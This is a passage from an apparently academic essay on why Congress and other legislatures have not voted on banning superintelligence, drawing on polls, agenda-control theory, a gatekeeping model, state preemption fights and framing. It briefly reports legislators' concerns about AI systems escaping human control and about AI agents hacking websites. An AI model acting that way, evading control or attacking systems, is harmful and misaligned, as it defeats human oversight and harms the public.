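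A small organized campaign can attract a lot of attention, so the premise also depends on what the wider public wanted. The most useful independent evidence comes from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), YouGov (2026), and a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

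Groups with a position on AI have asked more directly about bans. The Future of Life Institute released Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) alongside its statement. The AI Policy Institute, the research firm behind *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), has a sister organization for advocacy, according to its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*. Common Dreams reported on a survey by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, about the Sanders and Casar bill.

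| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | Never, 30%; only once confirmed safe and controllable, 34%; through normal business or as fast as possible, 16% |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly, 63%; about right, 19%; too slowly, 2% |
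| YouGov, 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens | Should AI be more or less regulated? | Much more, 48%; somewhat more, 27%; no change, 9%; less, 4% |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's? | Standards, 66%; ban, 21% |
| AI Policy Institute, same survey | The same | The ban, or no regulation? | Ban, 63%; no regulation, 17% |
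| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support for pausing advanced AI and prohibiting superintelligence? | Support, 68% |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | Too fast, 64%; about right, 27%; too slow, 8% |

About two-thirds of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. This view has probably spread since the first letter. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes an earlier survey in which 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it too slow and 19% were uncertain, which leaves about half who thought it too fast. But Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reports on a poll from September 2026.

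Support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative offered. Among the same respondents to the AI Policy Institute's survey, a ban won easily against no regulation but lost badly to mandatory standards. The institute found a similar shift on local data centres. Support for keeping them out was 57% when the alternative was data centres without AI rules, and 38% when it was data centres with safety requirements. A pollster who chooses the options therefore has some of the power that a committee chair has over a bill. The Data for Progress result of 68% is hard to compare with either figure because voters were asked about one proposal with no alternative.

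The 21% support for a ban over standards may also understate opposition to superintelligence, because the institute's ban would have covered every system more powerful than today's until research proved it safe, not only machines that outperform humans at nearly everything. When the institute asked whether companies should refrain from building AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control, 82% agreed. That figure probably overstates support for a ban, because people tend to agree with sensible-sounding statements, and a voter who wanted only safety standards could have agreed too.

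Bryson Gillette's result needs similar care. Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI. They learned that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that proponents expected enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks. Most voters have never had such a briefing. Respondents could also support several policies at once, and many must have supported both an immediate pause until safety was proven, which nearly two-thirds favoured, and slow and heavily regulated development, which nearly three-quarters favoured.

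The campaign's conclusions went further than its data. Hardin quotes Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, as saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", a figure he derived from the 5% who supported fast, unregulated development. Yet 16% of the same respondents were content for companies to develop superhuman AI through ordinary business or as quickly as possible, and another 16% were ambiguous. The main result also combines the 30% who said "never" with the 34% who said "only when safe". Both groups would vote for a moratorium today, but they might disagree once a lab claimed to have solved the safety problem.

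Campaign and independent pollsters both found large majorities for more control of AI, so comparing their polls does not show that the campaigns invented public concern. The differences between their results seem to come mostly from the form of the question. When YouGov asked whether the federal government should stop states from regulating AI, 31% of respondents were in favour, 40% were against and 30% were unsure. When the AI Policy Institute offered a compromise in which states could act until Congress did, only 16% chose to bar the states.

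There is also little sign that people wanted legislators to make the decision. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents favoured international scientific organizations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organizations, with technology companies fourth. In December 2025, Fox News found voters divided on who should steer AI. Men and people over 65 leaned towards Congress, while women and younger voters preferred the industry to monitor itself. According to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 80% of voters in a Fox poll that month wanted to go slowly. Many of them evidently did not see slowing AI development as Congress's job.

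### Preference and salience

A preference is what people choose when asked. Salience is how much weight they give the issue when deciding how to vote or whether to write to a politician. Legislators usually respond to both together, so a large majority with little at stake can lose to a small minority that cares a great deal.

Suppose a district has 70,000 voters. As in the Bryson Gillette poll, 64% want to hold back superhuman AI and 16% are content to see it built. If one in a hundred of the first group would change their vote over the issue, a member who supports a ban gains 448 votes. If one in twenty of the second group would do so, perhaps because they work in the industry, she loses 560. The member would be worse off for siding with a majority of four to one. (The switching rates here are invented, and no pollster seems to have measured the real ones.)

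Questions about a single issue are poor evidence of salience because respondents don't have to weigh it against other concerns, such as food prices. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, for example, 40% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely urgent and another 37% called it very urgent (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

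An AI bill has to compete with voters' other concerns for legislators' time. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran ranked highest when Gallup polled voters before the 2026 midterms. UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* puts the share who called each "extremely important" at 50%, 50% and 47%. Climate change ranked last of the 11 topics at 29%, and the report gives no figure for AI. After the election, about 20% of Americans told Gallup that the cost of living was the country's most important problem, and 16% named the economy in general, according to UA.News' *Задоволеність ситуацією у США впала до 18%*.

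No known series tracks where voters ranked AI among their priorities from 2023 to 2026. The nearest substitutes measure worry. In December 2025, a Fox News poll found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier. In June 2026, 74% of respondents to an AI Policy Institute poll expected AI to become a more important political issue.

Rankings can also mislead because they depend on which items the survey includes. In April 2026, Chapman University's annual survey of American fears had two AI worries in its top ten, with harm to politics third, at 51.9%, and harm to the economy seventh, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. This was the first year the researchers had included questions specifically about AI, so the survey can't show whether these fears had grown since the year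 before.

### The objection that nobody asked

A critic can use all this to reject the first premise. On this account, public opinion about AI was widespread but weak until 2026, and there was no constituency, meaning no group of voters who would reward or punish a legislator over it. Legislators ignored the development question for the same reason they ignore thousands of mild preferences, and nobody had to suppress it.

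The evidence for the earlier years mostly favours the critic. Between March 2023 and October 2025, the evidence of a demand for a decision is largely the fallback in the pause letter, and by the end of 2023 the campaigners themselves were asking for licences and audits. A poll majority for slower development is a preference about pace, not a request for a legislature to decide. It is also hard to identify a stable group that held this opinion. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over, while AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The two questions differed, but a politician seeking votes from opponents of superintelligence would not have known which age group to approach.

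The objection is weaker by late 2025. The Statement on Superintelligence publicly called for a prohibition, and a majority in a Bryson Gillette poll had said they would support a pause. Within a few months, some legislators also took up the cause. Polsby's condition, that a significant number of people wanted an outcome and did not get it, was probably met by then. Low salience could still explain why the demand failed, but it could no longer show that there was no demand.

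Defenders of the nondecision thesis reply that, even in the earlier years, people learned which issues were political partly by watching politicians fight over them. If no party takes a position on superintelligence and no legislature schedules a vote, a voter has no candidate to reward and no result to be angry about, so she ranks the issue low. Her low ranking would then be an effect of the empty agenda, which the critic mistakes for its cause. Few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, which fits this account. One respondent, a Minnesota truck driver who feared for his job, told the reporters, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". In the Bryson Gillette survey, 67% expected superhuman AI to be developed and only 23% thought that anything would prevent it. People in Gary who expected US Steel to object had a similar reason not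 to complain about the smoke.

But resignation about a technology differs from resignation about politics. The truck driver may have believed that no government could stop self-driving lorries. The reply could also be made equally well about any issue that few people care about, so it needs its own evidence.

The timing of changes in public concern could help show whether the empty agenda kept AI's salience low or voters had other worries. If the empty agenda was responsible, AI should have risen in voters' rankings after legislators took it up, even where nothing else had changed. If voters had other worries, a hearing or a bill should have made little difference, and their rankings should have followed events such as layoffs or accidents. The rise in worry that Fox News measured between 2023 and 2025 came without any vote in Congress on the development question. This counts against the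 idea that an issue must reach the formal agenda before people start to care, although worry does not necessarily change how people vote. The events of 2026 are harder to use, because the bills arrived in the same months as alarming behaviour by new models and disputes over data centres. The November exit poll on AI and data centres came after all of these, so it cannot be used to separate their effects.

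A comparison between places would be more convincing. Some localities held ballot measures on data centres in November 2026, while others faced similar proposals but had no legal way to put them to a vote. If residents in both groups had ranked AI equally before the campaign and those with a ballot measure ranked it higher afterwards, the vote itself would be the likely reason. A pollster could also test this by telling a random half of a sample that Congress was about to vote on a ban and the other half that it had no such plans, then asking everyone to rank the country's problems. A large gap between the halves would support the reply. Without such a result, the absence of a clear demand explains the quiet of 2023 and 2024 better than the claim that someone suppressed one.

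## Control of the legislative agenda

By late 2025 some people were asking for a ban on superintelligence, so a lack of demand can no longer fully explain why no vote followed. Their request had to get through a legislature, where most proposals fail without a vote because a few members decline to schedule them. Negative agenda control is the power to keep a proposal from coming to a vote. The political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins describe it in detail in *Setting the Agenda* (2005), a study of the US House of Representatives.

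Cox and McCubbins distinguish this power from positive agenda control, the power to bring a bill to a final vote. They argue that the majority party in the House works like a cartel. Its members let the Speaker and the committee chairs control what reaches the floor, and in return expect them to hold back bills that most of the party would oppose. Because blocked bills leave no votes to count, Cox and McCubbins used indirect evidence. They counted "rolls", bills that passed although most members of a party had voted against them. Over more than a century of House votes, the majority party was very rarely rolled, and the minority party was rolled far more often. The majority would have lost more often if its leaders had let every popular bill reach the floor.

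### The gates in Congress

After a member of Congress introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to one or more committees. Each committee's chair controls its agenda and decides which bills it votes on, as The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) explains. In the House, the Speaker and the Rules Committee then largely determine which bills go to the floor and whether members may amend them. In the Senate, the majority leader normally chooses what to bring to the floor.

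Senators can skip most of these steps by unanimous consent. Any senator may ask to pass a bill immediately, in the kind of request The Washington Times (2024) described, but one objection defeats it. Without unanimous consent, supporters of most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. If both chambers pass a bill, the president can veto it, and Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of the vote in each chamber.

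Only some of these gates directly prevent a recorded vote. If a chair never schedules a bill to ban superintelligence, no member has to take a position. If 55 senators vote to end debate on the bill and 45 vote to continue, the bill fails, but voters can look up how each senator voted. A veto comes after both chambers have voted. The 60-vote threshold and the veto could therefore explain why Congress has not enacted a ban, but they can explain the absence of a vote only through anticipated reactions, in which leaders refuse to spend time on a bill they expect to fail.

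Leaders who oppose the president on AI have some reason to expect a veto. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Donald Trump wrote he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". The Democrats won 56 Senate seats in November 2026, counting two independents who vote with them, according to The Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress’s Key Committees* (2026). Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 House seats. Without Republican votes, they would be four votes short of ending debate in the Senate. To override a veto, they would need 11 more senators and up to 31 more representatives.

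### A spatial model of gatekeeping

A simple model shows how one member can block a change that a majority wants. Policies lie on a scale from 0, which means no limits on AI development, to 10, which means a ban. Current law is at 1. The median member, with half the chamber on either side, prefers 5, which might mean requiring a licence for the largest training runs. The gatekeeper, perhaps a committee chair, prefers 2. All members prefer policies closer to their own ideal.

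If the gatekeeper lets a bill reach the floor and members can amend it freely, the bill will end at 5, because 5 would win a majority vote against any alternative. The gatekeeper foresees this. The final bill would be three units from her ideal, while current law is one unit from it, so she keeps the bill off the floor even though she would like the law to be slightly stricter.

To find every case in which she would do this, call the status quo Q, the median member's ideal M and the gatekeeper's ideal G. She blocks the bill when Q is closer to G than M is:

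|Q − G| < |M − G|

When G is below M, the gatekeeper blocks a bill if the status quo is less than M − G away from G. The blocked range therefore runs from 2G − M to M. With G at 2 and M at 5, the range is −1 to 5. Since the scale starts at 0, this gatekeeper would block a bill under any existing law looser than 5.

If the chair's ideal is 4 instead, and the median member's is still 5, the blocked range shrinks to between 3 and 5, and the status quo of 1 falls outside it. Current law is three units from the chair's ideal and the expected bill is only one unit away, so she allows a vote and the bill passes at 5.

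| Gatekeeper's ideal | Distance to current law, at 1 | Distance to the floor outcome, at 5 | Blocked range | What the gatekeeper does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 to 5 | Keeps the bill off the floor |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 to 5 | Has no preference |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 to 5 | Lets the bill through |

The result changes if the gatekeeper can also forbid amendments, as the House Rules Committee can. The gatekeeper at 2 would then offer a bill at 2, and the median member would accept it, because 2 is three units from her ideal of 5 and current law is four. Anyone reading the record would see that a majority voted for a new AI law, but not that the same majority would have preferred 5. A legislature can therefore pass several mild conduct rules while a gatekeeper keeps stronger proposals from a vote.

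The model also distinguishes voting on a ban from adopting one. A ban, at 10, would lose in this chamber even against current law, because the median member is five units from the ban and four from current law. But if members could offer amendments, one of them could propose the ban and get a recorded vote on it. The thesis that AI escaped legislative choice depends on whether members could vote on a ban, not on whether it would have passed.

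Applying the model to Congress is difficult because nobody knows where the median member stands on the development question. Members reveal their positions mainly by voting, and they have not voted on this question. The model also leaves out limits on floor time. A majority leader with no opinion on AI might still leave an AI bill off the agenda because he has a budget to pass.

### The Kennedy bill and unanimous consent

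On 16 September 2026 John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would have required anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch controlled by the company, not the government. Kennedy warned that a model able to improve itself might escape human control, according to A News, a Turkish broadcaster. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He said Congress should understand the technology better before imposing such a broad requirement, and asked whether doctors would have to put a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay.

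One senator, Paul, objected to Kennedy's request, and there was no roll call. A News reported that the Senate had "blocked" the effort, which makes it sound as if a majority had opposed it. If Paul had stayed silent, the bill could have become law without any record of where each senator stood, because the Senate does not count votes when it passes a bill by unanimous consent. The law would not have settled the development question either, since a company with a working kill switch could have gone on building more capable systems.

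Paul's objection resembles a nondecision in some ways, since he used an existing procedure to stop a demand and offered further study instead, but his stated reason was an ordinary one. According to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), he told reporters the next day that regulating a whole industry in a single day on the floor would be "crazy", and that Congress should first hear from people in the industry and debate how to regulate it. Many senators who wanted strict AI rules might have agreed that a national mandate deserved a hearing.

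Paul also objects to bills that have nothing to do with AI. In December 2024 he stopped Senate Democrats from passing a drone bill by unanimous consent, saying it needed more safeguards against government overreach. During a government shutdown, he and the Democrat Patty Murray blocked three of Kennedy's bills on pay for federal workers and members of Congress, according to *Paul, Democrats block Kennedy effort to pay federal workers during shutdown*, from Kennedy's office. In a floor exchange reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), another senator complained that Paul was holding up a "Spy Fridge" bill that the other 99 senators supported. That senator offered to lift his objection to Paul's bill concerning a Boys & Girls Club in Paducah, Kentucky, if Paul let the "Spy Fridge" bill pass. Paul's objection to Kennedy's AI bill fits this pattern and can be explained without the influence of an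 AI company.

Formally, Kennedy could also have asked a committee for a markup or the majority leader for floor time, but he chose unanimous consent because he thought nothing else could work soon. Before making his request, he told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that an AI bill was certainly impossible before the midterm elections and probably impossible in the session after them. He told Fox News that he saw "no appetite in my caucus to do anything". His caucus held the Senate majority, so this is better evidence than Paul's objection that the agenda was closed to AI bills, though Kennedy named no one.

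### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, proposed a bill that would have required the Department of Energy to set up a programme to test advanced AI systems and assess the risk of serious incidents, including a loss of human control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). A programme of government testing would probably score about 2 or 3 on the scale from 0 to 10.

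In mid-September the two senators wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. They argued that swarms of AI agents had recently hacked public websites and that industry-led evaluations were not enough. Solender (2026) first reported the letter in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The letter is a demand in the narrow sense that a nondecision requires, because the sponsors asked for a vote on a specific bill from the people who could schedule one. There is no known record of a floor vote on the bill by early December 2026.

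The leaders gave different reasons for doubting that any AI bill would advance. Senator John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, told Roll Call he did not see "a solution to the point that it's going to have a vote", citing the short calendar and other priorities. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, said it was working hard on a possible markup but wondered whether the parties could agree. John Thune, the majority leader, was writing his own bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and was unsure whether it would get any traction. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts that the Associated Press asked members of both parties that week and found that they expected nothing to happen. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed unfinished business such as the budget and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Virginia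 Democrat, said Congress never acted "until we have a holy heck moment".

Most of these reasons are unrelated to any wish to protect AI development. But politicians would usually rather blame the legislative schedule than admit they oppose a popular measure, so their explanations are weak evidence of their motives. Their pessimism may also have been partly self-fulfilling, because a senator who expects no vote has little reason to spend weeks negotiating a bill's text or to give up a favour for it.

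Thune's own bill fits the version of the model in which the gatekeeper writes the bill. He, Cruz and Klobuchar were drafting legislation on catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, and Semafor reported that frontier labs and advocacy groups were already commenting on the unpublished text. If Thune had brought it to the floor and barred amendments, senators would have voted only on his preferred limits. But we can't infer much from this, because a majority leader who wants a bill to reach 60 votes also has good reason to draft it privately with a member of the other party.

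Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, gave the clearest refusal. He said "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI", because the United States would lose its edge over China, and told the companies that they could slow down on their own if they wanted to. As Speaker, he had the power to keep a bill on AI development from the floor. Solender reported that Johnson had also signalled that the House would take no action on AI before a six-week recess that ended after the election.

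Johnson therefore comes closer than Paul to what premise 2 requires, an actor who kept the demand from the point of decision. But the bill to ban superintelligence was only days old, so he had barely had a chance to obstruct it. He also stated his position in public, where his own members could challenge it. House members can bring a bill to the floor without the Speaker's consent if 218 of them sign a discharge petition. If a petition for a superintelligence ban gathered 200 signatures, that would suggest Johnson was the main obstacle. If only 20 members signed, even with the Speaker's opposition well known, it would be more plausible that the House did not want the vote.

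### The dispute over a select committee

Several members tried to create a select committee on AI, which is a committee that a chamber sets up for a particular subject alongside its permanent ones. Its chair might be more sympathetic to AI bills, or at least less busy. The House would have to give the committee authority over legislation before it could send bills to the floor.

In February 2025, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led a House task force on AI, was pushing for a select committee. He told Axios' *What we’re hearing* (2025) that existing committees were resisting because they felt "we want to steal their jurisdiction away", which he denied. In December, the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a party commission on AI that had no power to move bills. He gave ex officio co-chair positions to the senior Democrats on the two most relevant permanent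 committees, Zoe Lofgren of Science and Frank Pallone of Energy and Commerce, according to *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission* (2025), from Lofgren's office.

The dispute returned as the Democrats prepared for a possible House majority. Ted Lieu of California privately asked Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee if the party won. Jeffries declined to rule one out in October 2026, but in November some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who had not taken a position. National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* explains that members settle such matters informally in the weeks after an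 election and write the result into the rules the House adopts in January.

Obernolte met resistance under a Republican majority, and Lieu's idea met the same resistance before a Democratic majority took office. This suggests that the chairs were defending their authority and would have done so whatever they thought of superintelligence. Lofgren, who expected to lead the Science Committee, named AI among her legislative priorities in an interview for FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. A chair in her position could oppose a rival committee because she wanted to write the AI bills herself.

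The effect on a ban would depend on who chaired the committees that would handle AI. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that more than 50 advocacy groups urged Schumer and Jeffries to keep allies of big technology companies from chairing those committees. In the model, the groups were trying to replace a gatekeeper at 2 with one at 4. The change of majority in January 2027 is a poor test of whether gatekeepers matter, because the election also replaced many ordinary members. If a ban reached the floor in 2027, it would be hard to tell whether the new chairs or a shift in the median member was responsible.

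### The attempt to close the state venues

A venue is an institution with authority over an issue. Campaigners blocked by a committee chair in Washington can try any of the 50 state legislatures, which have their own chairs and calendars. A federal law that removed the states' authority over AI would close all of those venues.

In 2025, House Republicans tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on state and local regulation of AI by putting it into a budget bill that also contained President Trump's tax cuts. The provision was nearly 300 pages into the text, according to a Democratic senator's speech in the Congressional Record's *AI Civil Rights Act*. A House member who disliked the moratorium could vote against it only by voting against the whole bill. This was positive agenda control, because party leaders attached a measure that might have failed alone to a bill their members badly wanted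 to pass.

They also chose a procedure with fewer points where a bill can be blocked. The budget bill went through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority instead of 60 votes but requires every provision to affect the federal budget. The same Democratic senator said he would raise a point of order, a formal objection that the moratorium broke this rule. He cited a letter opposing the moratorium that 260 state legislators from all 50 states, half of them Republicans, had sent to Congress that morning. Hawley promised to do everything he could to kill the provision, according to NOTUS's *Hawley Says He’ll ‘Do Everything I Can to Kill’ the AI Provision*.

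Another reconciliation rule hurt the moratorium because it lets senators offer amendments before the final vote, and the majority leader cannot simply decline to schedule them. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, used this rule to propose striking the moratorium, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Blackburn, 2025), she wrote that 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had spoken out against the moratorium. She wanted states to remain free to act at least until Congress passed national rules, and gave examples such as Tennessee's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

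The House passed the moratorium as part of a large bill. Within weeks, Blackburn forced a separate Senate vote on an amendment to remove it, and only one senator voted to keep it. The margin probably exaggerates the opposition, since senators who can see that an amendment will pass have little reason to record an unpopular vote against it. Even so, the episode is the best evidence in the American record that agenda control can conceal what members will support.

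Republican leaders kept pushing for a federal law to override state rules. Cruz and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, were leading figures in this effort, which other lawmakers repeatedly defeated, according to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. In November 2025 a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general again wrote to congressional leaders in opposition. The president then turned to an executive order, which he was preparing to release in the week of 9 December, according to Sludge's *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (2025). Such an order can tell federal lawyers to challenge state laws, but it cannot repeal them. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, likewise said that the order "can't preempt state legislative action", in a remark quoted by House Science Committee Democrats.

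The original FRONTIER Act, a narrower attempt in 2026, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years in return for national rules. That override could have stopped a state from banning work on superintelligence. By November, the bill's Democratic sponsor was rewriting it to override only state laws less strict than the federal law, which would presumably have allowed a state ban.

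The ten-year moratorium matches the fourth form of nondecision that Bachrach and Baratz described, a rule change that creates a new barrier. It was meant to keep state legislatures from deciding questions about AI that several of them had already taken up, but those questions were mostly about conduct. No state is known to have been considering a ban on superintelligence in the summer of 2025, so on the question of development, the moratorium would have blocked a demand that had not yet appeared.

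More importantly, the attempt failed and the states kept their authority. Within months, the governors of California and New York signed safety laws for frontier developers. The moratorium therefore cannot explain why no state is known to have voted on a ban. The threat of preemption might have discouraged some legislators from proposing one, but it did not stop them from proposing other rules that the industry disliked. A more likely reason is that a state ban would have limited effect, since a developer could move its research out of the state.

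### The gridlock objection

Critics of the nondecision thesis can accept all of this and still object that the thesis would also fit bills that stall for routine reasons. Congress does not vote on most bills, including many that nearly everyone supports, and only a small percentage of introduced bills become law. If the same committees, holds and deadlines that stop bills on refrigerators and federal pay also stopped a ban on superintelligence, the ban's failure needs no special explanation.

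The cases above mostly support the critics. Paul treated Kennedy's bill as he had treated others, and the committee leaders who opposed a new panel behaved as committee leaders usually do. Solender noted that Congress had gone years without passing several major bipartisan laws in one term, and that it now tended to do so only in a crisis. His examples were the large infrastructure and semiconductor bills and the gun safety law that Congress passed in 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. This is also Warner's point about the "holy heck moment." By that standard, a bill to ban a technology that did not yet exist was unlikely to get a vote even if no one worked against it.

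Supporters of the thesis can reasonably reply that gridlock benefits the companies, because current law lets them pursue superintelligence. But this is a diffuse bias in Debnam's sense, and it does not show that anyone suppressed this particular demand. Gridlock also worked against the companies on preemption, because they could not get Congress to override the states.

A stronger reply is that Congress did find time for some AI measures. House leaders put an AI provision into the most important bill of 2025, and the Senate voted on it within weeks. In November 2026, senators advanced a bill on permitting and data centres during a crowded session at the end of a Congress. Lack of time is therefore too simple an explanation, since leaders made time for measures they wanted.

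This comparison also has a weakness, because each of the other two measures had an advantage that a ban on superintelligence lacked. Backers of the moratorium on state laws could put it in a budget bill only because they claimed that it affected spending, and the data-centre bill concerned electricity prices, which voters were already paying. A fairer comparison would use bills with similar sponsors, opponents and dates of introduction, but no such study seems to exist, and the bills to ban superintelligence are too few and too recent to support one.

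Another problem is that several causes could each have stopped a ban. Johnson's opposition would probably have kept one from the House floor in 2026, and so might the shortage of time before the recess. In the Senate, a ban would have faced an unwilling majority leadership and then the 60-vote threshold. In Lukes's terms, Johnson's power may have been operative without being effective, because the bill would have failed even without his opposition.

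### Legislatures with fewer gates

The British and New Zealand parliaments have fewer procedural obstacles to legislation than Congress, but neither is known to have voted on the development question. A British government with a majority in the Commons faces no 60-vote threshold or presidential veto, and the House of Lords can usually only delay a bill that the Commons wants. New Zealand's Parliament has a single chamber. A legislature can therefore fail to vote on the question without the obstacles peculiar to Congress, and removing them would not have been enough to produce a vote.

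Having fewer gatekeepers does not always weaken agenda control. Ministers control most of the House of Commons' time, so one gatekeeper in Westminster can do what takes several in Washington. In the spatial model, one gatekeeper is enough if it is inside the right range. Britain's small number of gatekeepers shows that American gridlock is not the whole explanation, but it does not show that agenda control is unimportant.

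Places where outsiders can force a vote would be more informative. Swiss citizens can demand a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures, and the federal parliament must take a position on the proposal before they vote. No such vote on superintelligence is known. The American ballot measures of November 2026 dealt only with data centres, although a town could hardly have decided for the whole country whether superintelligence should be developed.

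If gatekeepers had been holding back a strong demand, it would probably have appeared first in places like these. It did not, which suggests that demand before 2026 was too weak to need much blocking. Johnson's refusal and the expectations of senators in both parties matter more for the last months of that year, when members of Congress had a proposed ban to consider. Even then, the ban's supporters had not shown that they could win over a committee chair, 218 House members or 60 senators.

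## Technical and competitive framing in legislatures

Framing means presenting an issue so that some considerations and remedies seem relevant and others do not. It could have prevented a vote on transformative AI at an earlier stage than agenda control does, because it influences which bills legislators write. A legislator who regards AI as a product with safety defects will write a bill on testing, and one who regards it as a contest with China will write a bill on chips or research funding. If hardly any legislators regard transformative AI as something a country might decline to build, there will be hardly any bills against it for committee chairs and other gatekeepers to block.

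### Policy images and venues

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones use the term policy image for how people commonly understand and feel about a policy. They argue that an issue's image and its venue tend to change together. American nuclear power is their best-known example. In the 1950s most politicians saw it as a source of cheap electricity, and a joint committee of Congress that favoured the industry oversaw it. Critics later presented it as a threat to health and the environment, which gave other committees, state regulators and the courts a reason to get involved. They asked about accidents and radioactive waste, and the publicity made nuclear power's image worse.

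Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, describe a similar process in state laws on AI from 2019 to 2022. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required proof that software for assessing defendants before trial was free from bias. Opponents denied that there was racial bias to correct, or said that the unfairness of cash bail mattered more than a theoretical problem with algorithms. Supporters then emphasized transparency, because nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. The legislature unanimously passed an amended bill that opened the software to public inspection but dropped the test for bias. The new framing was not the only reason for the change, since some people had also doubted that such a test was possible.

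Legislators have sometimes put a technology on hold. In 2022 Colorado paused purchases of facial-recognition tools by police and public schools. All six academics who gave evidence supported restricting purchases, and the bill won some Republican votes, whereas a Colorado bill about discrimination by insurers' algorithms had passed on a party-line vote a year earlier. But the pause applied only to purchases by public bodies, and companies could continue to develop facial recognition.

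### Four frames for AI

Suppose a company announces that it will train a system meant to outperform people at all scientific research. Legislators could respond in at least four ways without asking whether anyone should build it.

Legislators could treat the announced system as a technical risk and ask how to measure and reduce the danger. The remedies would include tests for dangerous abilities, safety standards, and a threshold of computing power above which extra duties apply. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments and a record of any procedures for shutting a system down. A company could comply with all 15 and still build the system it announced. Even a strict test applies to one model at a time, and a developer whose model fails can change it and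 try again. Tests also cannot establish whether the company's goal is acceptable.

Legislators could assume that somebody will build transformative AI whatever the law says, and ask how society should prepare. In 2023 William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. Legislators who believe this may still support retraining for workers or a gradual release of new models, but they have no reason to vote on whether to allow something they think they cannot prevent.

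Legislators who see transformative AI mainly as a prize in a competition with China will ask which country will have it first. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell also wanted to win, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). A month later Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, played his colleagues a clip from *The Matrix*. He said that the film's rogue machines were a form of AGI and that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI" (U.S. Congress, 2025). The machines in the film have escaped human control, but the danger he saw was that China would control them. In June 2026, the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee called America the superhero and China the supervillain of the AI contest, according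 to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026).

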